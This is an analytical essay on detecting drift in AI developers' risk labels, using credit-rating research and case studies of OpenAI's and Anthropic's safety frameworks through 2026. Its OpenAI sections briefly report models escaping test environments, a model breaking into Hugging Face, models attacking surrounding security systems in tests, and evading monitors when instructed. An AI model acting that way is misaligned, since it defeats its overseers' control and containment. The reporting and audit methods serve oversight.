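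| Ten models from 2026 | 8 | 3 |

Under the 2025 definition, the number of High models rose from three to eight because the models had become much better at hacking. But the developer had raised the threshold enough to hide this improvement. It published the top-left and bottom-right figures, which showed three High ratings in each year, so readers might have concluded that nothing had changed.

Re-rating 2026 models under the 2025 definition and 2025 models under the 2026 definition guards against relying on a definition that no longer distinguishes between models. If every 2026 model completed all twenty tasks, they would all be rated High under the 2025 definition, even if some were far more capable than others. The 2026 definition may require evidence that nobody collected in 2025, in which case raters should answer "can't tell" instead of guessing.

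A written definition usually leaves room for judgement, so the raters should also re-rate the old models under the old definition, without seeing the original labels. If they can't reproduce those labels, they are reading the definition differently from the developer, and any difference they find in later labels may come from that. At least two people should rate each case independently. If they often disagree, the definition was probably loose enough to allow either label, and the auditor should be slow to accuse the developer of changing it.

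### Credit ratings held to a constant standard

Researchers have applied this idea on a large scale to credit ratings. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts, from AAA at the top through AA, A and BBB to the riskier "speculative" grades. Over several decades, the average rating of American companies got worse. This could mean that the companies had become riskier, that the agencies had become stricter, or both.

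Blume, Lim and Mackinlay (1998), in *The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt*, tested the second explanation on companies rated between 1978 and 1995. They used an ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. Amato and Furfine (2003), in *Are credit ratings procyclical?*, describe the method and repeat it. It assumes that each company has an unseen risk score:

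risk score = year term + weighted company characteristics + random error

The characteristics include the company's size, debts, profit margin, ability to cover its interest payments and the riskiness of its shares. Cut-off points divide the scores into grades, and the method finds the weights, cut-offs and year terms that best fit the ratings the agency gave. The year term detects drift because it shifts the score of every company rated in that year. For example, if the cut-off between A and BBB is 4.0, a company whose characteristics add up to 3.8 gets an A when the year term is zero. If the year term later rises to 0.3, the same company with unchanged characteristics scores 4.1 and gets a BBB.

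Blume and colleagues found that the agencies' standards had become stricter, which explained at least part of the apparent decline in American companies' credit quality. Someone who had only plotted the share of companies in each grade would have attributed the decline to the companies. Unlike stock ratings, which inflated, these ratings became harsher, even though companies generally pay the agencies for them and might be expected to receive lenient ones.

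Later work found the same pattern over longer periods. In Amato and Furfine's data, with 10,144 observations from 1981 to 2001, the drift would turn a typical AA company into an A company in 7.5 years if its characteristics stayed the same. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2011), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, found a fall of three notches (single steps, such as A+ to A) between 1985 and 2009. The result held when they followed only companies already in the sample in 1985. They also fitted a statistical model to ratings from 1985 to 1996 and used it to predict ratings from 1997 to 2009, which is the same as rating new cases under the old definition. The gap between the predicted and actual ratings measured how much stricter the agency had become.

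The result of a drift test depends on which part of the scale one examines. Blume and colleagues had studied only the safer, "investment-grade" companies. Alp's *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* (2013) found that between 1985 and 2002 the standard for those companies tightened by 1.1 notches, while the standard for speculative companies loosened by 0.6. After 2002 both tightened. An average over the whole scale would have partly hidden the opposite drifts in the earlier period. Most of the new customers were in the speculative group, where standards loosened, which fits the suspicion that agencies were lenient to win business. An AI developer could likewise tighten the standard for its top tier while loosening it for a lower one, so an auditor should report each boundary separately.

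A stricter standard might also be justified, because an agency should demand better figures for the same grade if the economy has become riskier for borrowers or company accounts less trustworthy. Baghai and colleagues checked this against interest rates in the bond market. Among companies with the same rating, investors charged less interest to those that the stricter standard had hurt most, but this offset only an eighth to a third of the effect of the lower rating. Investors apparently regarded the tightening as partly unjustified. Default rates were inconclusive in the working paper, but the published version, Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), reports that defaults declined over the period, which also suggests that the agencies had become too strict.

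Krystyniak and Staneva (2024), in *The myth of tightening credit rating standards*, dispute that standards generally tightened. They attribute most of the apparent trend to two stock-market measures, a company's market value and the volatility of its shares. When they instead compared each company with the average company of its time, their statistical model explained the ratings better and showed little sign of increased strictness. This is a serious objection because agencies describe their ratings as rankings, and a company that stays the same size while most others grow should rank lower.

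The credit-rating studies don't settle whether the agencies drifted, but they show that an auditor has to decide before testing whether a "low" risk label means low compared with other current models or low in absolute terms. If risks are rising everywhere, a developer can apply the relative standard consistently while the absolute risk of models labeled "low" steadily increases. The auditor should work out which standard the developer promised and test the labels against it.

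Amato and Furfine also point out that an old rating may remain in force because nobody has reviewed it. In their full data, the state of the economy seemed to have little influence on ratings. But when they used only the 2,353 cases in which S&P had just issued or changed a rating, the agency was stricter in downturns and more lenient in booms. An AI developer may likewise carry over a label because a new model seems similar to the last one. An auditor should mark such labels in the table and repeat the test without them.

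There are far too few AI risk labels to fit an ordered probit, so the practical alternative is to re-rate them by hand. Outsiders could check more directly if developers published the numerical thresholds behind their decisions. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) studied over 20,000 S&P reports from 2008 to 2020, many of which gave the level of debt or cash flow at which S&P might downgrade the company. The year did not help explain the thresholds, so they had no general trend towards strictness or leniency. But only about 32% of breaches led to a downgrade or a more negative outlook within a year. A published threshold can stay the same while the rater becomes more or less willing to act on it, so the auditor must check the decisions as well as the thresholds.

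### Step 4: Have people order the phrases without knowing the dates

Euphemism depends on how words sound to readers, so the auditor needs readers to judge it. The auditor removes dates and the names of models and developers from the phrases in the table, then shuffles the phrases. Raters rank them from most to least worrying. Each phrase should still name the harm it describes, because a "low" risk of a pandemic is more worrying than a "low" risk of spam.

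Raters should not know the documents' dates, because people who expect the language to have softened will tend to find that it has. This rules out anyone who remembers the system cards. Language models are also doubtful raters because they may have learned the documents and their dates in training. Testing specialists and ordinary readers separately is useful, since they may disagree about a mild phrase as much as large and small investors did about the stock rating "hold".

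A milder phrase is a euphemism only if it describes an equally serious finding. One group of raters should therefore compare the phrases, and a second group should rank the evidence behind each label without seeing the label. Suppose 20 people in the first group compare an older phrase with a newer one, and 15 find the older phrase more worrying. If the two were equally worrying, at least 15 would choose the older one only about 2% of the time, so the newer phrase is probably milder. If the second group judges the evidence to be equally serious in both cases, the developer has softened its language. If the second group finds the newer evidence less serious, the developer may have accurately described a safer model.

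### Step 5: Tabulate what each label required

To detect a changed consequence, the auditor sets out what the same label obliged the developer to do at each date. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as important if it affects the scope, the threshold, who acts, how binding the obligation is, what the developer must disclose or what has to happen. These make good rows for the table. For the hypothetical developer's High label, it might look like this:

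| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All models | Released models only |
| Threshold | 10 of 20 hacking tasks | 10 of 20 hacking tasks |
| Action before release | Try to break the safeguards | Review the safeguards |
| Who acts | An outside team | The developer's own staff |
| Force of the obligation | "Must" | "Will normally" |
| What the developer publishes | The full findings | A summary |
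| Exceptions | None | A competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards |

The threshold is identical in both years, so step 3 would reveal no problem, yet a High rating requires much less in 2026. Small changes in wording matter too. Zhu gives the example of a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. One version promises that it "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning after deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. In the next version, it "may be updated if deemed necessary".

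The last row matters because an exception can override everything above it. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' frameworks now allow them to lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that one more such model would add little to the danger. Even if that is true, the exception means a reader cannot tell from the label alone which safeguards are in place, because they also depend on what a competitor has done.

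The auditor should also record what the developer did each time it gave the label. A company that keeps "must" in its framework but skips the outside test has changed the label's consequence without changing the text. A company can also weaken the text but continue its old practice.

### False alarms

Labels can change without any drift in the standard, most obviously because the models changed. If raters applying the old definition give the new models the same labels as the developer did, the standard has not moved. The entropy of the labels can also fall because the models have become more alike, in which case their test scores should have bunched together as well. If the scores still vary widely, the labels no longer reflect real differences between the models. But if this happened because every model has passed the top threshold, the developer is not at fault and needs to add a new tier.

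Better tests can make a model look more dangerous than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose an old model scored 40 on the old hacking test and a new model scores 65 on a better one. To find out how much of the 25-point difference came from the test, an auditor can run the old model on the better test. If it scores 60, the change of test accounts for 20 points and the change of model for only 5. This comparison requires running at least one model on both tests, so developers should keep old models available for testing after they withdraw them from sale.

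With very few cases, chance can produce a striking pattern. Suppose a developer issues one Low, one Moderate and one High label in the first year and three Moderates in the second. The entropy falls from 1.58 bits to zero, but randomly shuffling the six labels between the years would make the second year all Moderate 20% of the time. Now suppose the developer issues one Low, two Moderate, two High and one Extreme label in the first year and six Moderates in the second. Shuffling these labels would make the second year all Moderate only 3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. Even then, the auditor should count a model and its minor variants as a single case, since they will usually get the same label for the same reasons.

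A run of severe labels given as a precaution can be mistaken for a rise in danger or a lower standard for "High". To avoid this, the auditor should record whether each label rests on a finding or only a suspicion, and compare each group with earlier labels of the same kind. The auditor should also check how many of the precautionary labels later testing confirms. Readers can treat these labels almost as findings if testing confirms eight out of ten, but they are much weaker evidence if it confirms only two.

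Finally, unreleased models may be missing from the record, much as companies disappeared from the stock ratings when analysts dropped them. Suppose a developer releases ten models in one year, seven rated Low and three High. The next year it builds ten similar models but releases only the seven rated Low. The published share of Low labels rises from 70% to 100% without any change in the standard. A list of all the models the developer tested, with their labels, would let an auditor correct for this. If the developer discloses only that it withheld three models, the auditor can still calculate that the share of Low labels among all ten should be between 70%, if none of the three qualified for the label, and 100%, if all of them did.

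## OpenAI's tiers from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its risk scale in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Both versions are still available, so an auditor can check what "High" and "Critical" meant at each date. The labels on OpenAI's models have since become more severe, unlike stock ratings, which became more flattering. But OpenAI also changed how it defines the labels and what they require, and some of those changes made a severe label harder to reach or less restrictive.

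### The original scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. In each category, OpenAI would rate a model from Low to Critical, once before adding safeguards and once after.

OpenAI used a model's rating without safeguards to determine how well it had to protect the model against theft. With safeguards in place, the model had to be rated Medium or lower for OpenAI to release it, and High or lower for OpenAI to continue developing it. OpenAI could therefore release a model rated Critical without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its rating to Medium.

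OpenAI planned to rate a model twice, running the same tests before and after adding safeguards. The first rating would show what the model could do, and the second would show what remained possible with the safeguards in place. The framework's sample scorecard, for example, rated an imaginary model Medium for persuasion before safeguards and Low afterwards.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

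Version 2 has only two tiers, High and Critical, and both describe capability. The table compares what the two versions required.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What a tier describes | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability |
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring the rating down to Medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the rating down to High | Development must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
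| How OpenAI checks the safeguards | Repeat the capability tests | Assess each safeguard separately |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders run tests if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available |
| If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may relax its own, if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |

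OpenAI had good reasons for some of these changes. The 2023 rules support its explanation for dropping Low and Medium, since they treated models at both levels the same way. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the remaining two tiers as thresholds tied to specific commitments. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI also called repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach". A model that has learned to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, but a user who gets around the refusals can still obtain that knowledge, so the low score would overstate the protection.

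This change removed the label for residual risk. Under the old scale, a released model could be rated Low or Medium after safeguards. OpenAI now can't release a High or Critical model unless it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so every such model it releases has the same verdict. A reader has to study the evidence to learn whether the protection is barely adequate or very strong.

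OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion. It argued that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would instead rely on rules for its models' behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI had removed the category, though that wording could suggest it had only lowered a rating. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would have been rated Critical in 2023 and would have no persuasion rating today.

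The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment" and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI more or less conceded the second point. Version 2 describes safeguards for High models in detail but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical.

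### The definitions moved in both directions

Some thresholds changed along with the tiers:

| Critical threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Exploit them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| Biology and chemistry | One route was helping *anyone* to create a known threat | OpenAI removed this route | Harder to reach |
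| AI research | Do AI research autonomously, such as finding a way to double computing efficiency | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for months | Probably harder to reach |

In the change log, OpenAI explained the new categories but did not mention that it had reworded the cybersecurity and biology thresholds. The rewording changed the standards, though anyone can find the changes by comparing the two texts. One threshold became stricter and the other looser, so describing the overall change as either would hide this difference, as it would have for the credit ratings that Alp studied.

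The High threshold for cybersecurity also seems to have become easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to develop "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or carry out a whole attack when given a detailed strategy. In 2025 a model could qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". An old Medium rating therefore may not be equivalent to "below High" on the new scale.

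This difference matters for Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a web file was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer. This is strong evidence that Astra meets the 2025 definition, but it falls well short of the "all software projects" required by the 2023 one. Both definitions also have a second criterion, which a model meets if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. If Astra meets it, the model would have been Critical in 2023 too. OpenAI's summary of its finding follows the first criterion, so a careful rater using the 2023 definition could only conclude "at least High, possibly Critical".

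The old wording was probably a mistake, because hardly any attacker could break every piece of software, and a threshold that high would have triggered the alarm too late. But part of the step from High to Critical may be due to the new wording rather than the model.

### Less early warning

In 2023 OpenAI justified its four tiers by saying that gradations would help it "get in front of escalating threats". A model could reach Medium in cybersecurity by, for example, halving the time hackers needed for important tasks. That rating would have required nothing of OpenAI, but outsiders would have learned from it that models had begun to help attackers.

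OpenAI has instead given warning through announcements. It warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and gave ChatGPT agent that rating the next month. In December 2025 it announced that it was planning for High in cybersecurity, and the first model with that rating followed in February 2026. Bloomberg, like Axios, read a capability tier as a level of risk in its headline on the December announcement, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). For Astra, the public had 25 days between the first warning of Critical and the rating itself. In an example in the 2023 framework, OpenAI's staff foresee a Critical rating in cybersecurity six months ahead. OpenAI may have had private forecasts for Astra, but outsiders could not use those to prepare.

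Test scores can supply some of the detail that a tier label omits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's scores on four tests for Critical capability in biology, along with the score on each that would suggest the model had reached that level. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. One test asks a model to predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as the 0.529 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another test, about mutations in a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. A specialist can learn much more from these numbers than from "High", but a legislator or customer is unlikely to find them.

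### The labels, model by model

OpenAI scored six systems under the first framework: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. It wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, so all six were below High in those areas. The table adds the main later releases.

| Model | Released | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
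|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Before April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Mid-2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
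| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

Some of the "below High" entries follow from OpenAI's later statements about which released model was the first to be High in a category. The table omits some models, including the February 2026 model that was first to be High in cybersecurity and specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, whose system card is on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

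For the eight models released since July 2025, the entropy of the labels is zero in biology and chemistry, 1.56 bits in cybersecurity and 0.54 bits in self-improvement, out of a maximum of 1.58 bits for three outcomes. All eight models have the same biology and chemistry label, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The cybersecurity label varies only between generations, so it adds no information for a reader who already knows a model's generation. The three GPT-5.6 models were all High, and both GPT-6.2 models are Critical.

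The labels can therefore show that OpenAI's models have become more dangerous if misused, but they are little help in choosing between models sold at the same time, even though those models differ. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had adapted the safeguards "to each model's capability profile", although all three models had identical tiers. Among the GPT-6.2 models, only the self-improvement label varies, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) used it to tell them apart.

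The biology column also combines ratings based on findings with ratings based on suspicion. OpenAI "decided to treat" ChatGPT agent as High and used the same words for GPT-5's thinking version. In one of its 2025 system cards, OpenAI explained that it did not have "definitive evidence" but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach", according to text preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents.

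More than a year later, the matter was still unsettled. Astra exceeded the relevant score on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be useful. In the card, OpenAI concludes that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and adds that laboratory studies might change this. Yet in the card's summary, OpenAI says it "determined" that Astra reaches High. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI used "determined" again for GPT-6.2 in November, although he reports that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly. Someone who reads only the summaries could think OpenAI had confirmed its suspicion.

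### How Astra became Critical

A security incident and a risk label both slowed OpenAI down in summer 2026. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks to secure its research systems. This pause was a response to the break-in, not to a risk label, and it included some of Astra's training, although Astra had not been involved.

The rating process became public on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. The article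 also noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. Those escapes gave reason to doubt that the company could contain a more capable model.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements but that a significant number of tasks were still on hold. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

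OpenAI slowed work on Astra but never reported halting development, a step that version 2 requires for a Critical model. It can argue that it did not have to halt, because it only suspected that Astra was Critical until the end of August and had tightened its safeguards by then. A stricter reader could reply that Astra had the same abilities on 7 August as on 1 September. The wording of the rule allows either view. Because the obligation starts with the developer's own finding, the developer also has a reason to take longer to reach it, though 25 days is not long for tests of this kind.

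In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing attacks on well-protected critical systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. Two days later OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organizations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users.

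On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model with High self-improvement capability that it had made available to the public. The threshold is an effect on research equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The new label had few consequences of its own because Version 2 requires only High-level security controls for it, which the model's other ratings already required.

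### The promised rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026. In August it promised to "evolve" the existing one to cover safeguards during both training and release, and to involve outside organizations. But the September announcement used the April 2025 definition of Critical word for word, and the GPT-6.2 ratings use the same tiers and categories. OpenAI therefore reached Critical without the update it had expected to make first.

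Readers could mistake two other OpenAI documents for the rewrite. *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

OpenAI has changed its practice without changing the framework. Since August, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These rules apply based on how a model compares with GPT-5.6 Sol, not on its tier, and the framework's description of "High" does not mention them.

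The people who apply the scale may also have changed. The 2023 framework made OpenAI's preparedness team responsible for the tests and the scorecard. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the people who rated Astra may not be the ones who rated its predecessors. That is a reason to re-rate some old models and check whether the new ratings match the original ones.

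### Rising labels as evidence of candour

Every change in the table is towards a more severe label. OpenAI also rated ChatGPT agent High before it had firm evidence, much as an analyst might downgrade a company on suspicion. In the earlier worked example, an issuer just over the threshold slants the evidence to get under it. OpenAI instead placed a doubtful case above the threshold and accepted the extra safeguards. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's capability tiers have not followed the pattern of stock ratings.

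But labels can rise and still lag behind the models' abilities. If hacking ability rises fast enough, even a developer that always rates its models one tier too low will eventually have to rate one Critical. To rule out such a lag, an auditor would need to know that OpenAI fixed its thresholds before it saw the scores. For Astra's biology tests, OpenAI says it was working on replacements for two older tests before it began testing the model. It based the new thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but doesn't say in the card when it set them.

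The later High ratings are also weaker evidence of candour than the first, because they required less new work. According to Version 2, OpenAI can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. Once it had built protections for ChatGPT agent, it could rate GPT-5 High in biology without building a new set from scratch. The first High rating in each category and the first Critical rating are the best evidence of OpenAI's willingness to accept a burden.

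### Whether "Critical" now forbids less

In 2023, OpenAI required safeguards that brought a Critical model down two tiers before release. In 2026, it released a Critical model two days after announcing the rating. The consequence of a Critical rating changed in one respect, because OpenAI replaced a fixed target with its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

It is harder to say whether Astra would have failed the old rule. The 2023 framework also allowed the release of a model that was Critical before safeguards, and it mentioned limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard. OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced features in this way. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. It is unknown whether Astra would have rated Medium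 with these safeguards, because OpenAI no longer publishes such a rating.

The old rules also called for "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but it leaves open whether the test results would have counted as dependable evidence.

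In other respects, a Critical rating now brings more precautions than the 2023 framework required. For example, OpenAI has monitored every use of Astra with tools since 7 August. But the test of whether the precautions are enough is now less definite.

OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards have become repetitive. It called them "our most robust yet" for GPT-5.6 and "our strongest safeguards yet" for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. Each claim may be true, but the strongest safeguards so far can still be too weak for a more capable model. According to the GPT-6.2 card, resistance to some attempts at trickery also got worse in testing, which led OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse. If inflation is under way at OpenAI, it is more likely to be in these phrases than in the tiers.

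### Danger labels as publicity

A severe capability rating may help sell a model. Customers may take a Critical rating as a sign that the model is powerful, and the verdict on safeguards as a sign that it is safe to buy. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertised its perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI had cited two days earlier as evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI also gave the August warning to a news outlet before anyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

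The choice of categories fits the suspicion that OpenAI wants its warnings to double as advertisements. OpenAI has tiers for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and it expects all three to bring large benefits. It has none for persuasion, deliberately underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards, which few customers would pay for. OpenAI says the dangers without tiers don't meet its criteria, for example because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. That is plausible for some of them.

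However, the rating was a burdensome way to advertise. It brought delays and extra checks on users, and OpenAI held back the features that security customers would want most. OpenAI could have advertised the test score without any of this. The evidence for the rating was also specific, and included two previously unknown flaws that OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. Publicity may have affected how OpenAI announced the rating, but it isn't needed to explain why OpenAI gave it. OpenAI also publicised unflattering findings. Its safety summary for Astra disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. No tier covers this finding, so a reader who looked only at the labels would miss it.

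## Anthropic's safety levels and its words for risk

Since 2023, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have come to guarantee less, mostly through changes the company announced, while the phrases it uses to describe residual risk have become more severe.

### What "ASL" has meant

| From | Meaning of "ASL-3" |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A class of models, and the safeguards they need |
| October 2024 | A set of safeguards, required once a model reaches certain capability thresholds |
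| May 2025 | The same, except that security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The safeguards that Anthropic maintains for some existing models |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these changes and gives reasons for most of them. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and introduced separate capability thresholds, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model. Anthropic disclosed this redefinition, which separated a model's capabilities from its safeguards, two things that readers easily confuse. However, the level no longer shows how capable a model is, so nobody can convert an old phrase such as "an ASL-2 model" exactly into the new terms.

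The same update weakened the consequence of reaching the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached it would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. From October 2024, it would trigger only further testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original trigger while it was still working out what the threat was, and now believed that such abilities did not require ASL-3. That may well be right, but an automatic trigger is useful because the developer can't reconsider it when a model gets close, and the update showed that Anthropic could reconsider this one.

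Anthropic also removed protection against distillation (training a copy of a model on its answers) from the ASL-2 security standard. It argued that models at that level were not yet capable enough to be harmful. ASL-2 then required less protection than before, which would have been a plain case of inflation if Anthropic hadn't disclosed the change.

Anthropic had recently broken some of the rules it relaxed. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin. The new version extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the deadline had encouraged rushed testing, and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are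 plausible, and few companies would have volunteered the information. Still, an auditor who only counted violations each year might mistake easier rules for better compliance.

### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. It reasoned that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

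The reason is sound, but the promise also kept Anthropic from fitting the definition of ASL-4 to a model, because it had to write the definition before it had a model to rate. Without the promise, outsiders have to trust Anthropic not to do this. Under the drift test, dropping the promise is a changed consequence, since reaching one level no longer obliged Anthropic to define the next.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about who ASL-3 security has to keep out. The standard already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The amendment extended this exemption to all state-compromised insiders, and to sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

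Anthropic argued that ASL-3 did not need to cover these people. It said the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting help with weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, than through theft of the model, which few employees would be capable of.

Anthropic narrowed the standard a week before it had to meet it, so it may have been adjusting the promise to what it could deliver. But the timing would be much the same if it had acted in good faith, because people tend to find the flaws in a rule when they are about to apply it. The best test would be whether Anthropic's security already met the old wording on 14 May. Whatever the motive, the change made the safeguards label easier to earn. Anthropic disclosed it in the changelog, but a customer who knew only that a model had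 "ASL-3 protections" would not have learned that the standard no longer required protection against some insiders.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, the levels were part of a commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

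Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of the new version. Governments had moved slowly. The highest levels might require security that no company can achieve without a government's help. And the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than expected, with models remaining in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low, but the results did not show that they were high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

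Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Defining them that way would have inflated a safeguards label. Anthropic chose instead to stop defining higher levels in advance.

The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when a company can't show that its models are safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces his criticism and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* narrowly sided with Anthropic, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse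 to weaken their own commitments.

Calvin is right about the text. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in only two situations, and both depend on its rivals. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This is the largest change in consequences in Anthropic's record. Anthropic also explained it better than any other change, and stated it clearly in the announcement.

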